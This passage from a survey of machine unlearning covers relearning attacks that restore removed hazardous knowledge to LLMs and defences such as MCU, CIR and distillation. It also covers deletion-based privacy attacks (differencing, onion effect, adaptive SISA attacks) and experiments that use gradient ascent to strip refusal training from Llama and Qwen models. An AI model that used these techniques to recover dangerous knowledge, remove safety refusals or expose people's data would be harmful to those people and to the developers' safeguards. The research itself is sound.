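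One precaution is to train on some of the forgotten facts and test on others that can't be worked out from them. Xiao and colleagues did this with the cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The original Llama-3.1-8B answered 57.6% of them correctly, and RMU reduced this to 28.7%. After training on four fifths of the forgotten material, the model scored 54.6% on the remaining fifth. Measured from the 25% expected by guessing, it had recovered about 91% of its original ability. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work that found recovery above 88% with the same kind of test.

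Some of this gain could come from practice with the format or with the subject in general. Measuring that requires giving the same training to a model that never learned the facts, and TOFU's retrained model serves this purpose. Song and colleagues trained each unlearned model on some of the forgotten authors, tested it on the others, and subtracted whatever the retrained model gained from the same training. Models with higher internal-access scores beforehand recovered more (correlation 0.35) and needed fewer steps (correlation −0.70). But the score could not predict which facts would return. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning often blocks a route that many facts share, so training on a few of them reopens it for the rest.

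This resembles what Luo and colleagues saw in ordinary fine-tuning, where a model that had stopped writing French could recover it at once.

Relearning results mean little unless the model still works on other tasks, because a model that unlearning has broken may also fail to relearn. In Ataee and Triantafillou's relearning test, the model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points on the dangerous questions, and one treated with a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Models treated with gradient ascent and two other destructive methods regained about one point at most. Those models had collapsed, so a short round of training could not restore much.

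An unlearned model sometimes recovers what it had unlearned without anyone intending it. Users often round a model's weights to save memory, and this can erase the changes that unlearning made. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.521 to 0.524, for example, rounding to two decimal places turns both values into 0.52. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes this kind of rounding among its recovery tests, and explains that developers keep the changes small to preserve the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless tasks can also undo unlearning, as Xiao and colleagues note.

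### Methods that aim to resist relearning

Some unlearned models recover little or none of the removed knowledge when they are trained on it again. Song and colleagues tested TOFU models, some of which an independent internal check had marked as deeply changed. After relearning, the deeply changed models recovered 2.5% of the tested answers if they had been unlearned with gradient difference and none if they had been unlearned with RMU, compared with 80% and 69.5% for models that the same methods had changed less deeply. The deeply changed gradient-difference models also kept more of their general ability than the others. So further training can apparently remove this kind of knowledge if the settings are right. This may be easier with TOFU than elsewhere, because the models had learned those facts in a short fine-tuning run, whereas knowledge from pretraining is probably more connected to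 everything else.

Xiao and colleagues have an explanation for why relearning usually works so fast. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only a little along the many others. The directions with high variance carry features that many texts share. Most unlearning methods mainly change the model along these, and so does relearning, even when it uses different facts. For a simplified version of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the unlearning that T steps of relearning reverse along direction k:

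share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 99% of the change along a high-variance direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only about 4.5%. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the high-variance directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that the loss acts on the others.

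Sondej and Yang (2025) present a related method in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. CIR removes common patterns from the activations and gradients before computing each update, to avoid damaging general abilities. The table compares the two methods' results on the cybersecurity questions. MLP breaking is another forget loss, which pushes the outputs of some layers away from their original directions.

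| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1 |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0 |
| MLP breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7 |

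With the best combination, the model regained only about a fifth of its original advantage over guessing and lost almost no general knowledge, which is a large improvement. MCU hardly helped on its own. The formula also implies that an attacker who trains for a hundred times as long could reverse the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues argue that the relearning signal along such directions would average out before then. But these figures come from one relearning procedure, and anyone who has downloaded the weights could try others.

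Rupa and Andy went after the trace that their probe detects. Their method, probe-geometry alignment, penalises the difference between memorised and control texts only along the direction w that the probe reads. For each pair of texts and each chosen layer, it adds

(w · [h(memorised text) − h(control text)])²

to the ordinary training loss, and it finds w again every few steps because the direction moves. On Pythia-70M, this made each token of the memorised texts about 26 times less probable, while the model kept 88.6% of its general ability by their measure. Training the model to refuse made the tokens about 2.9 times less probable and kept 79.4%.

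The probe's accuracy can then fall below 50%, which means that some of the information remains. A probe that gets every label wrong still separates the two groups perfectly, because an auditor could swap its answers. A more demanding version of the method reduced a newly trained probe's accuracy to chance in the middle layers, but the model lost more of its general ability.

Training against an internal test can backfire more seriously. Song and colleagues added their own access score to the unlearning loss as a penalty. The strongest penalty lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that came back after relearning rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The training had apparently moved the knowledge to where the test didn't measure it. Developers who use an internal test in training therefore need a different one to check the result.

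Distillation goes further because it can discard the old weights. The developer unlearns the data from one model, then trains a new, randomly initialised model to imitate it. In the essay *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a researcher who worked on this method reports that such a student relearned slowly even though its outputs matched the unlearned model's, because it had never built the internal structure that supports the knowledge. The random start seems to matter. When Rupa and Andy instead trained the memorising model itself to imitate one that had never memorised the text, it stopped reciting, but their probe still reached an accuracy of 0.922. This is weak evidence, since on Pythia-70M the best of several layers can reach 0.929 by chance about one time in twenty. The researcher now doubts that anyone will find an efficient way to remove knowledge robustly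 after training. On this view, a developer has to damage the model enough to destroy the relevant structure, and even that may not be sufficient.

### Models that never learned the material

For knowledge from pretraining, the closest thing to a retrained model is one whose developer filtered the material out before training. In experiments, filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats. Filtered models are a useful control for relearning tests. If an unlearned model regains the knowledge much faster than a filtered one, the new training data alone can't explain the difference, so some of the old knowledge must have survived.

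Filtering has its own problems. Labelling harmful text accurately is expensive at the scale of pretraining, and larger models learn more from each example, so a small amount of harmful text that gets past the filter could be enough for them to learn something dangerous. A developer who wants one version for vetted biologists and another for the public would also have to train two models.

Anthropic and AE Studio have tested a design called GRAM that might avoid the second training run. It adds extra neurons to every layer, grouped by category of dangerous knowledge, and text from each category updates only that category's group. The developer can then remove a group, much as with the experts in FlexOlmo. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used the design in any of its production models.

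Both approaches require the developer to know before training which data might need to be removed. That is feasible for virology, where the developer can list the topics. Neither approach helps a person who finds out a year after a model's release that their medical history was in the training data.

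## What a deletion changes for other people and other data

Deleting data can affect people who never asked for a deletion. The new model may reveal more about someone whose data stayed, or lead a lender to turn down a loan application that the old model would have approved. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because retraining from scratch would have the same effects. But models also change when a developer retrains on the same data with a new random seed. The developer can attribute an effect to the deletion only if it is larger than the changes caused by a new seed, or is consistently in one direction.

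### What two outputs reveal together

In the simplest kind of leak, a deletion reveals the data that was deleted. Suppose a company publishes the sum of 4, 7, 9 and 12, which is 32. The owner of the 12 then withdraws it, and the company publishes the new sum, 20. Neither sum alone reveals any of the four numbers, but anyone who saw both can subtract one from the other and get 12. Researchers call this a differencing attack.

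In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) accept that people may take this risk with their own data if they understand it, but they worry that one person's deletion can expose somebody else. Their simplest example uses the median, which they define as the lower of the two middle values when the number of values is even. Consider ten 0s, a single value w that is either ¼ or ¾, and twelve 1s. The median of these 23 values is the twelfth, which is 1 whatever w is. Alice owns one of the 1s and asks for its deletion. The median of the remaining 22 values is the eleventh, which is w, so the deletion has revealed another person's exact value to Alice.

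Deleting one point can also expose another in k-means clustering, if the operator reruns the standard algorithm after every deletion. Suppose an attacker who owns some of the points deletes one at the far right. The right-hand centre moves left, and a point near the border may switch to the right-hand cluster. If the left-hand cluster had five points with a mean of 2, and now has four with a mean of 1.5, its sum has fallen from 10 to 6, so the point that switched is 4. The attacker sees only the centres, but can often work out the cluster sizes because they must be whole numbers. In simulations, Cohen and colleagues exposed individual points several times over a series of deletions.

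### A private task that deletions make public

An exact median is never very private, since it is always somebody's value. One could therefore blame the leak on the median and not on the deletion. Cohen and colleagues answer this by constructing a task for which they can prove two things:

- Without deletions, a differentially private program can solve the task, so its output reveals very little about any one record.
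- If the program has to keep solving the task as people leave, which is what retraining does, an attacker who owns a few records can delete them in turn and reconstruct almost the whole dataset.

"A few" here means a number that must grow with the dataset, but can grow as slowly as you like. The privacy guarantee is weaker than usual because it allows a larger δ, but it still prevents anyone from reconstructing even 1% of the records. Under a stricter guarantee, the attacker needs somewhat more than log(1/δ)/ε² records.

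A simpler version of the construction, called CountMod, shows how the attack works. Each record is a whole number from 1 to n. The program counts how often each number occurs and reports roughly how many of these counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One record changes the answer by at most 1, so a little noise hides its effect. The secret data contain a random half of the numbers, once each, and the attacker owns another 3n copies of every number.

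The attacker deletes two copies of each number in a group to find out how many of those numbers are secret. In the table, n is 4, the secret numbers are 2 and 3, and the group contains 1 and 2.

| Number | Secret copies | Attacker's copies left | Total | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

One total leaves a remainder of 2, so exactly one of the numbers 1 and 2 is secret. The attacker then deletes a third copy of each, so the number of remaining copies is again a multiple of 3, and asks about another group. After about n well-chosen questions, the attacker can reconstruct nearly all the secret numbers, unless the noise in the answers is at least about √n.

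This attack is inefficient because it uses about 3n² records to expose n/2. Cohen and colleagues improve it by building the questions into the program's task. The number of dummy records in the dataset determines which question the program has to answer, so deleting some dummies makes it answer the next one. If each output answers a large batch of questions, a few deletions are enough to get answers to all of them.

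Retraining on the same data with a new seed could not do this, because it would answer the same question again with different noise, while each deletion makes the program answer a new question about the people who stay. The theorem shows that even a perfect match with the retrained model does not guarantee privacy for everyone else. The task is artificial, though, and the theorem does not show that ordinary models leak this badly.

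### Definitions that protect those who stay

Cohen and colleagues also sort earlier definitions of deletion by whether retraining satisfies them. Retraining satisfies the definitions of Cao and Yang, Ginart and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Sekhari and colleagues, which all treat it as the ideal. It also satisfies two others that depend only on what the operator still holds after the deletion. None of these definitions rules out the attack.

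Retraining fails some stricter definitions of deletion, but these rule out too much. Deletion-as-compliance, from 2020, requires everything other people see to look as if Alice, the person deleting her data, had never contributed. A public bulletin board can't satisfy this, because others may have read Alice's message before she took it down. An exact sum can't satisfy it either. A weaker version from 2022 lets others notice that Alice deleted something, as long as they can't tell which of two records it was, but it still excludes bulletin boards and exact sums. A 2023 definition also excludes them, and because it applies to each output separately, it can miss leaks that appear only when someone compares outputs.

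Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects only the people who stay. Write A(D) for the first output, y₁ to y_k for the deleted values, and A(D, y₁) for the output after the first deletion. The algorithm A is undeleted-safe for k deletions if some other program, the simulator Sim, can imitate the whole series of outputs from the first output and the deleted values alone:

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, y_k))

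Someone who sees the outputs before and after a deletion then learns nothing more about the remaining records than the first output and the deleted values already revealed. Stronger versions of this requirement let the attacker choose each deletion after seeing the previous output. Releasing an exact sum meets the requirement, because anyone can subtract the deleted value from the first sum to get the second. Releasing an exact median does not, because the new median reveals w, which an observer could not have worked out from the first median and Alice's 1.

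Two exact unlearning procedures can differ in how well they protect the people whose data remains. Suppose an operator publishes a sum with random noise added. Retraining after each deletion means adding up the remaining numbers and drawing fresh noise. An attacker who deletes 99 known numbers one by one then has 100 noisy sums, and can make the noise ten times smaller by adding the deleted numbers back and averaging. The operator could instead subtract each deleted number from the sum already published, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. The noise then stays the same, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Both procedures are exact because, after any given deletion, their outputs have the same probability distribution.

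The same approach works for models built from a small number of stored counts, like Cao and Yang's, if the operator adds noise to the counts once at the start. Cohen and colleagues give no such procedure for neural networks. Their definition also doesn't require any deletion, since a program that publishes one answer and ignores every request satisfies it. The definition is therefore useful only together with a definition of unlearning.

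### The privacy onion effect

With neural networks, removing the training examples that are easiest to detect can make others easier to detect. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. They used membership inference to measure how exposed each picture was, then removed the 5,000 most exposed, which were mostly unusual or mislabelled, and repeated the experiment. The table shows how many training pictures the attack caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

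| Pictures attacked | Caught |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, before the removal | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 that stayed, before the removal | 0.1% |
| The 45,000 that stayed, after the removal | 0.6% |

The attack caught about six times as many of the remaining pictures after the others were removed. Randomness in training explains almost none of this increase, because the exposure scores Carlini and colleagues computed from two separate groups of 100,000 models had a correlation of 0.9998. The smaller dataset isn't the reason either, because removing 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 least exposed, left the attack about as successful as before. The effect was also just as large when 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from another dataset replaced the removed ones, which suggests that it wasn't caused by freed capacity for memorising other pictures.

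The most likely explanation is that an unusual picture is less exposed when the dataset contains others like it. If a dataset has several oddly painted lorries, for example, no single one makes much difference to the network, but the last one stands out once the others are removed. For the ten pictures whose exposure had risen most, excluding those with duplicates, removing 25 well-chosen others produced more than half of the increase. In one case, removing ten pictures raised the attack's success rate from 66% to 81%, where guessing gives 50%.

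The effect of deletion on the people who remain therefore depends on who leaves. If people ask for deletion at random, the experiment suggests that the average exposure of the rest changes little. But if a company tells people how exposed they are, the most exposed are the most likely to leave, and others lose protection when they do. An earlier finding that someone's data were safe may then no longer hold.

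### E-mail addresses in a language model

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, looked for the onion effect in language models. They inserted e-mail addresses from a public archive of the energy company Enron's messages into Wikipedia passages, using each address only once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on the resulting text. Then they gave it 25,000 short prompts from random web pages and collected every training address that appeared in its replies. In the deletion experiments, the model always chose the most probable next token.

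In the first deletion experiment, the researchers removed every address the model had produced, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the first one had not. After four rounds of removal, the model produced no more addresses, though other prompts or random sampling might have found some. In the second experiment, the researchers removed a random tenth of all the addresses, and this also exposed addresses that the first model had not produced.

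To see whether chance could explain this, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five more models without removing anything. In all five comparisons, and for both kinds of removal, the models trained after a removal revealed more unique addresses than these controls. However, the controls seem to have had the same starting weights and data order as the original model and to have differed from it only through small variations in hardware computation, which is a weaker test than using new seeds. Removing an address also shifts the text that follows it, because the training program joins the passages and cuts them into blocks of 128 tokens. Controls with a different data order would show how much of the effect comes from this shift.

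The original model already predicted the newly exposed addresses more easily than addresses that were never exposed, so they were probably close to appearing in its output from the start.

Adding addresses had a clearer effect. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the addresses. With random sampling of the next token, the model trained on half of them revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. As others were added, the models also revealed more addresses of people who were in every dataset, with the number rising more than sevenfold in the largest case. This suggests that when many people leave, those who stay usually become safer. The random removal suggests the opposite, perhaps because losing a tenth of the addresses matters less than the reshuffling. On this evidence, nobody can predict whether one person's deletion will help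 or harm another particular person.

Addresses can also reappear without any deletion. In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues saved and tested a checkpoint after each tenth of the training. The model produced some addresses at one checkpoint, stopped producing them, and produced them again later, when it trained on text that shared fragments with them. It first produced others well after training on them, which Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorisation. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses.

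To test whether shared names were the cause, the researchers took 177 such addresses, removed the later text containing the names in them, and repeated that part of the training. Only 10 still came out. Some of the others would have stayed hidden after any change to the data. When the researchers replaced the later text with other passages from the same source, four addresses they tracked came out in only 36% of trials. At that rate about 63 of the 177 would have come out, so the shared names do seem to matter, although four addresses are a small sample. A developer who relies on later training to hide somebody's address could therefore expose it again by training on text about people with similar names.

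### Decisions about other people

A deletion can also change the decisions that a model makes about others. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, argue that it is unfair if a loan depends on whether some unrelated person's record happened to be in the training data. For a person x and a training set S, they define

LUF(x) = largest value of |P[x gets answer k from a model trained on S] − P[x gets answer k from a model trained on S without record i]|

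where the largest value is over all records i and all answers k. They fixed the seed, so that each probability was 0 or 1. On each of five datasets, they removed 100 records one at a time (50 for a set of faces) and looked for people whose prediction changed in at least one case.

Removals affected about 7% of people in a set of German credit records and about 10% in US census data. Every removal changed the prediction for at least one other person. In one example, a network predicted with 87% confidence that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a degree earned more than $50,000. After the record of a 39-year-old man who had left school in the 11th grade and worked in the service industry was removed, it predicted that she did not. That removal changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset.

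The largest effect was on a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. 77% of the cases changed in at least one of the 50 removals, and the network's confidence that one pair of different people matched fell from 84% to 7%. The 77% figure probably overstates the effect of deletion, because the program kept drawing new pairs of faces during training, which added randomness that the fixed seed did not fully control.

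Black and Fredrikson then retrained with 100 different seeds and no removals. New seeds changed more predictions than the removals did on the credit data and pictures of clothing, but fewer on the census data and brain recordings. Overall, the two effects were of similar size. The network probably learned nothing in particular about the woman from the man's record, and removing it probably just changed the course of training, like the small disturbances that Kwok and colleagues tested. She still has reason to complain that the model is unstable, but refusing deletion requests would not fix that.

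Linear models changed far fewer predictions, except on the face task, for which they were poorly suited. Almost all the predictions that did change were close to the borderline. Differential privacy also helps by limiting LUF to e^ε − 1 + δ, which is about 0.105 when ε = 0.1 and δ is tiny.

### Advice that stops working

Some lenders use a model to tell rejected applicants what would get them accepted, such as a higher income. Researchers call this advice recourse. In the ridge regression from an earlier section, deleting one point lowered the slope from 2 to 1.5. Suppose a bank calculates a credit score by multiplying the slope by an applicant's savings in thousands of dollars, and approves scores of at least 10. Before the deletion, the bank tells an applicant to save $5,000. When she returns with the money after the deletion, her score is 7.5 and the bank rejects her again. She would now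 need about $6,670.

Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, searched data on law students' grades and on home loans for the deletions that invalidate the most advice. For linear models, removing five well-chosen records invalidated up to 95% of the advice, though the paper's abstract puts the number of records as low as two. For a mathematical approximation of very wide neural networks, it took about nine. Random deletions did far less damage, so these figures describe the worst case rather than the effect of ordinary deletion requests.

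The formula for linear regression shows which records are critical. Removing record i changes the weights by

d = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ × rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

Here X is the table of all the inputs, xᵢ is the input of record i, rᵢ is the model's error on it, and hᵢ measures how unusual it is. The weights therefore change most when the deleted record is unusual and the model fits it badly. Many of the pictures behind the onion effect were also of this kind. When Pawelczyk and colleagues left the most critical records out of training, the share of invalidated advice fell by up to six percentage points.

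Here too, a new random seed can be as disruptive as a deletion. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) tested advice on networks that differed only in their random seed or in one training record. In the worst case, the advice failed 94% of the time. A bank that regularly retrains a neural network can therefore break its promises even if nobody asks for a deletion.

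Asking applicants for a little more than the minimum works for linear models, which have a single boundary between approval and rejection. A neural network can have many boundaries, so an applicant who moves further from one may come closer to another. Black and colleagues instead look for advice in regions where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation*, design advice to remain valid under the worst possible deletions, with proofs for linear models and some non-linear ones. A bank could also honour the advice it has already given, whatever the new model predicts.

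### Fairness between groups

Deletions can have a more systematic effect if some kinds of people request them more often than others. Exact unlearning then leaves a skewed estimate, as in the earlier example of coin flips. If many customers from one district who repaid their loans withdraw their data, the retrained model will treat every new applicant from there as riskier. Retraining with a different seed doesn't fix this, because the remaining data are misleading.

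*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) measured how deletion affects fairness on three datasets, covering income, bank customers and reoffending. It compared full retraining with SISA and with AmnesiacML, which stores the weight changes from each minibatch and subtracts those from minibatches that held deleted data. One fairness measure was the rate of favourable decisions in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the other group. Deletions spread evenly over the data hardly affected fairness. When deletions were uneven, SISA gave fairer results than the other two methods.

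Small differences like these need to be compared across random seeds. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that accuracy for different groups varies between training runs, mainly because of the order of the data. Changing that order for a single epoch shifted accuracy between groups but barely affected the model's overall performance. Zhang and colleagues averaged over five splits of each dataset, which reduces this noise but may not remove it, so their result for SISA is best treated as tentative.

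An unlearning method that matches the retrained model will also reproduce any unfairness in that model. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) proposes a method for models whose loss includes a fairness term, and tests it separately on random deletions and on deletions from the minority and majority groups. The fairness term can offset some of the unfairness a deletion causes, but it can't restore what the model would have learned from the deleted records.

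### Requests meant to do harm

Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could also try to expose a particular person's data by requesting the deletion of the records that hide it. For ten pictures that had been almost perfectly safe, removing 25 other chosen pictures raised the attack's advantage from 0.02 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. The attacker would need to own the records to be deleted or persuade their owners to withdraw them.

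Poisoned data could stay hidden in much the same way. Suppose an attacker adds 108 and −92 to the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 12. The mean is still 8, so a check of the model finds nothing wrong. The attacker then asks the operator to delete −92, and exact unlearning correctly raises the mean to 28. To prevent this, the operator would have to find the 108 among the records that nobody has asked to delete.

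## Training order, repeated requests and consistency over time

Developers train a model in several stages, new data arrive, and people ask for deletions at different times. Ideally, the system is consistent, meaning that it behaves the same way after any two histories that leave the same data. It then makes no difference when a deleted record arrived, or whether it was ever there. Since training is partly random, "the same way" means that each behaviour has the same probability after either history, as in the definition of exact unlearning.

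A developer who retrains from scratch after every deletion request, always by the same procedure, mostly gets consistency over time without further measures. Methods that need less computation start from the current weights, which depend on all earlier training and deletions.

### Two orders of the same training

Language models usually go through pretraining and then several shorter stages, such as training to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study how the order of these stages affects unlearning. They call an unlearned model retrain equivalent if the average squared distance between its predictions on test inputs and those of the retrained model is small. Their result concerns local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set.

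The proof is about a linear model trained in two stages. Each stage minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

Here X and y are the stage's inputs and correct answers, θ is the model's weights, and θ_prev is the weights before the stage began. The second term is a ridge penalty that keeps the new weights near the old ones, so the model retains some of what it learned earlier. Model AB trains on dataset A and then B, and model BA trains on B and then A.

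Suppose a model has one weight that starts at 0, and μ = 1. Datasets A and B each have a single point with input 1, and the right answer is 4 in A and 10 in B. Each training stage then moves the weight halfway towards that dataset's answer. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 2 and then 6, while training on B and then A moves it to 5 and then 4.5. If the owner of A withdraws it, training on B alone would give 5.

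Gradient ascent on A pushes the weight away from 4. With a learning rate of 0.25, each step multiplies the distance from 4 by 1.5.

| Steps of gradient ascent | AB | BA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 5.13 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 10.75 | 5.69 | 5.06 |

BA passes the right value of 5 between steps 1 and 2. AB starts above 5 and moves further away with every step. No number of steps works for both models, and a developer who has only the weights and the forget set can't tell which kind of model they have.

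With many weights, k deleted examples and a learning rate η, the difference Δ between the two models after t steps is

Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) X_UᵀX_U

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and X_U holds the inputs of the forget set. The right answers don't appear because they cancel when we subtract one model's update from the other's. M stretches the difference between the two models' weights only in directions that the deleted inputs cover. For example, if each model has two weights and the deleted input is (1, 0), a difference that starts at (1.5, 0.7) changes only in its first component. That component grows by 50% at every step, while the second stays at 0.7.

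Yu and colleagues prove that, for data drawn from continuous distributions, some of the initial difference almost certainly lies in the stretched directions, so the gap between the two models' predictions eventually grows exponentially. Once the predictions are far apart, they can't both be close to those of the same retrained model, so at least one of the two models is not retrain equivalent.

The exponential growth comes partly from gradient ascent, which would eventually drive even a single model far from the retrained one. Developers stop long before that or use gentler methods such as NPO. The theorem does not establish how much the order matters over the few steps they take in practice.

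### Four orders of the same four stages

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, placing the refusal stage first, second, third or last and keeping the other three stages in the same order. Retraining without the refusal stage would be the same for all four versions, so successfully unlearning that stage should make them behave alike.

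The researchers then used one epoch of local unlearning to remove the refusals. The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 similar phrases. They used half the learning rate for the two largest models, so the columns are not comparable.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
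|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.48 | 5.3 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.33 | 10.1 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.62 | 8.1 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 0.5 | −0.86 |

Unlearning was slowest when the model had only just learned the refusals, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. In the largest Qwen model, the refusal phrases even became more likely on average. The effect appeared in 13 of the 15 combinations of a model and an unlearning method (gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO). Both exceptions were Qwen models with SimNPO. The effect is a problem for deletion because a model has also had the least time to forget the data it learned last.

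One likely reason is that gradient ascent starts slowly when the model assigns very high probability to a text, as it would right after training on it. This can't be the whole explanation, because some pairs of Llama models started unlearning with almost identical predictions and still diverged within a few steps.

The order also affected how the models' other abilities changed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the change in accuracy after gradient ascent differed across the four orders by 24 percentage points for Llama 2 13B, 28 for Qwen2.5 14B, and between 12 and 57 for the other three models. The large models had only one run per order, so chance may account for some of these differences. The smallest Qwen model was run with four random seeds, and its results for each order varied little between seeds over the first few steps.

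When Yu and colleagues raised the learning rate for the smallest Qwen model, the version that had learned the refusals last was still the slowest to forget them, and it also lost the most other knowledge. Training order therefore affected more than the speed of unlearning, so continuing for longer with the slow models may not be enough.

Training order can also determine whether a model forgets an idea or only one wording of it. In a smaller experiment, a Llama model learned three answers to each of 40 unsafe questions: a refusal and two differently worded openings that agree to help. The researchers taught these in all six orders, then used gradient ascent against one of the agreeing answers. In the two orders where the model had learned that answer first, the other agreeing answer also became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted answer did.

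The impossibility result doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, change the original training to prepare for deletion, or have a certificate based on wider access to the data. It therefore doesn't apply to SISA, the Newton update, noisy fine-tuning on retained data, or gradient ascent with a retain term, although in the last case a small sample of retained data may not remove the dependence on order. According to Yu and colleagues, the choice is between giving up locality, equivalence with the retrained model, or the ability to unlearn without knowing the training history.

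### Requests that respond to the model

People often ask for deletion because of something a model has revealed about them. Researchers call a request adaptive if it depends on the system's earlier outputs. Ginart and colleagues' definition of exact unlearning excludes such requests because it requires that people choose what to delete independently of the trained model.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* gives an example in which SISA, which trains separate networks on random shards of the data, stops being exact. The dataset contains two copies of every example and is split into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for examples in its own shard and a dummy answer for everything else. The majority vote is correct only if the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time.

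Suppose there are 300 different examples and the vote is right on 200 of them. An attacker asks the operator to delete those 200. The vote is wrong on all 100 that remain, because both copies of each are in the same shard. Retraining from scratch would split the data randomly again and get about 67 of the 100 right. SISA still carries out each deletion as designed, but the attacker chose the requests by looking at the results of the random split, so the split of the remaining data is no longer random.

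The same paper also tests an attack on SISA using real image networks trained on three datasets, assuming that the operator publishes every shard's network. A network tends to be overconfident about pictures it was trained on, so the attacker can guess each picture's shard by finding the network that gives the correct label the highest confidence. The researchers deleted the pictures that seemed to be in half of the shards, then checked whether those shards' networks had become less accurate than the rest. With full retraining this would happen half the time, but with SISA it happened at a clearly different rate. Adding a modest amount of noise during training defeated the attack with little loss of accuracy, though a better attack might require more noise.

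The paper's proved remedy is to hide the program's random choices. If the published predictions are differentially private with respect to the random split and seeds, a guarantee for requests chosen in advance also holds for adaptive ones, in a slightly weaker form. Every prediction reveals a little about the split, so the operator has to retrain everything after roughly

ε² / (8ε₁² × ln(1/δ))

predictions, where ε₁ is the privacy parameter of a single prediction and ε is the total allowed. With ε = 0.5, ε₁ = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives about 2,260 predictions, which a busy service might make in minutes. The paper itself concedes that its bounds are too loose to be useful in most realistic settings. Methods that use no randomness, such as subtracting from stored counts, don't have this problem, and neither do methods that draw all their noise after the request arrives.

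### When perfect retraining gives a record away

In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2022) argue that even perfect retraining can reveal a deleted record if deletion requests are adaptive, meaning that they depend on earlier outputs. Suppose a program publishes the sum of a dataset that contains −2, 2 and a third number, which is either −1 or 1. Everyone with a negative number withdraws if the sum is negative, and everyone with a positive number withdraws if it is positive. The new sum is then 2 if the third number was −1 and −2 if it was 1, so anyone who knows the rule can work out the deleted number.

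| Third number | First sum | Who withdraws | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

Anyone who knows how people react can work out the deleted third number from the second sum, without seeing the first sum or the requests. The second sum is exactly what retraining would give, but it still reveals the deleted number because that number affected who stayed. Chourasia and Shah suggest a more realistic version, in which a model exposes one person and many members of that person's group then withdraw. A later model that represents the group poorly could reveal which group the person belonged to.

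For this attack to work, the attacker needs a good idea of how people respond, and in the strongest versions the attacker can design the responses. Preventing it also goes beyond what most people would expect from a deletion, since no part of the second sum was computed from the deleted number. But if a company promises that a person's secret will be safe after deletion, retraining is not enough to keep that promise.

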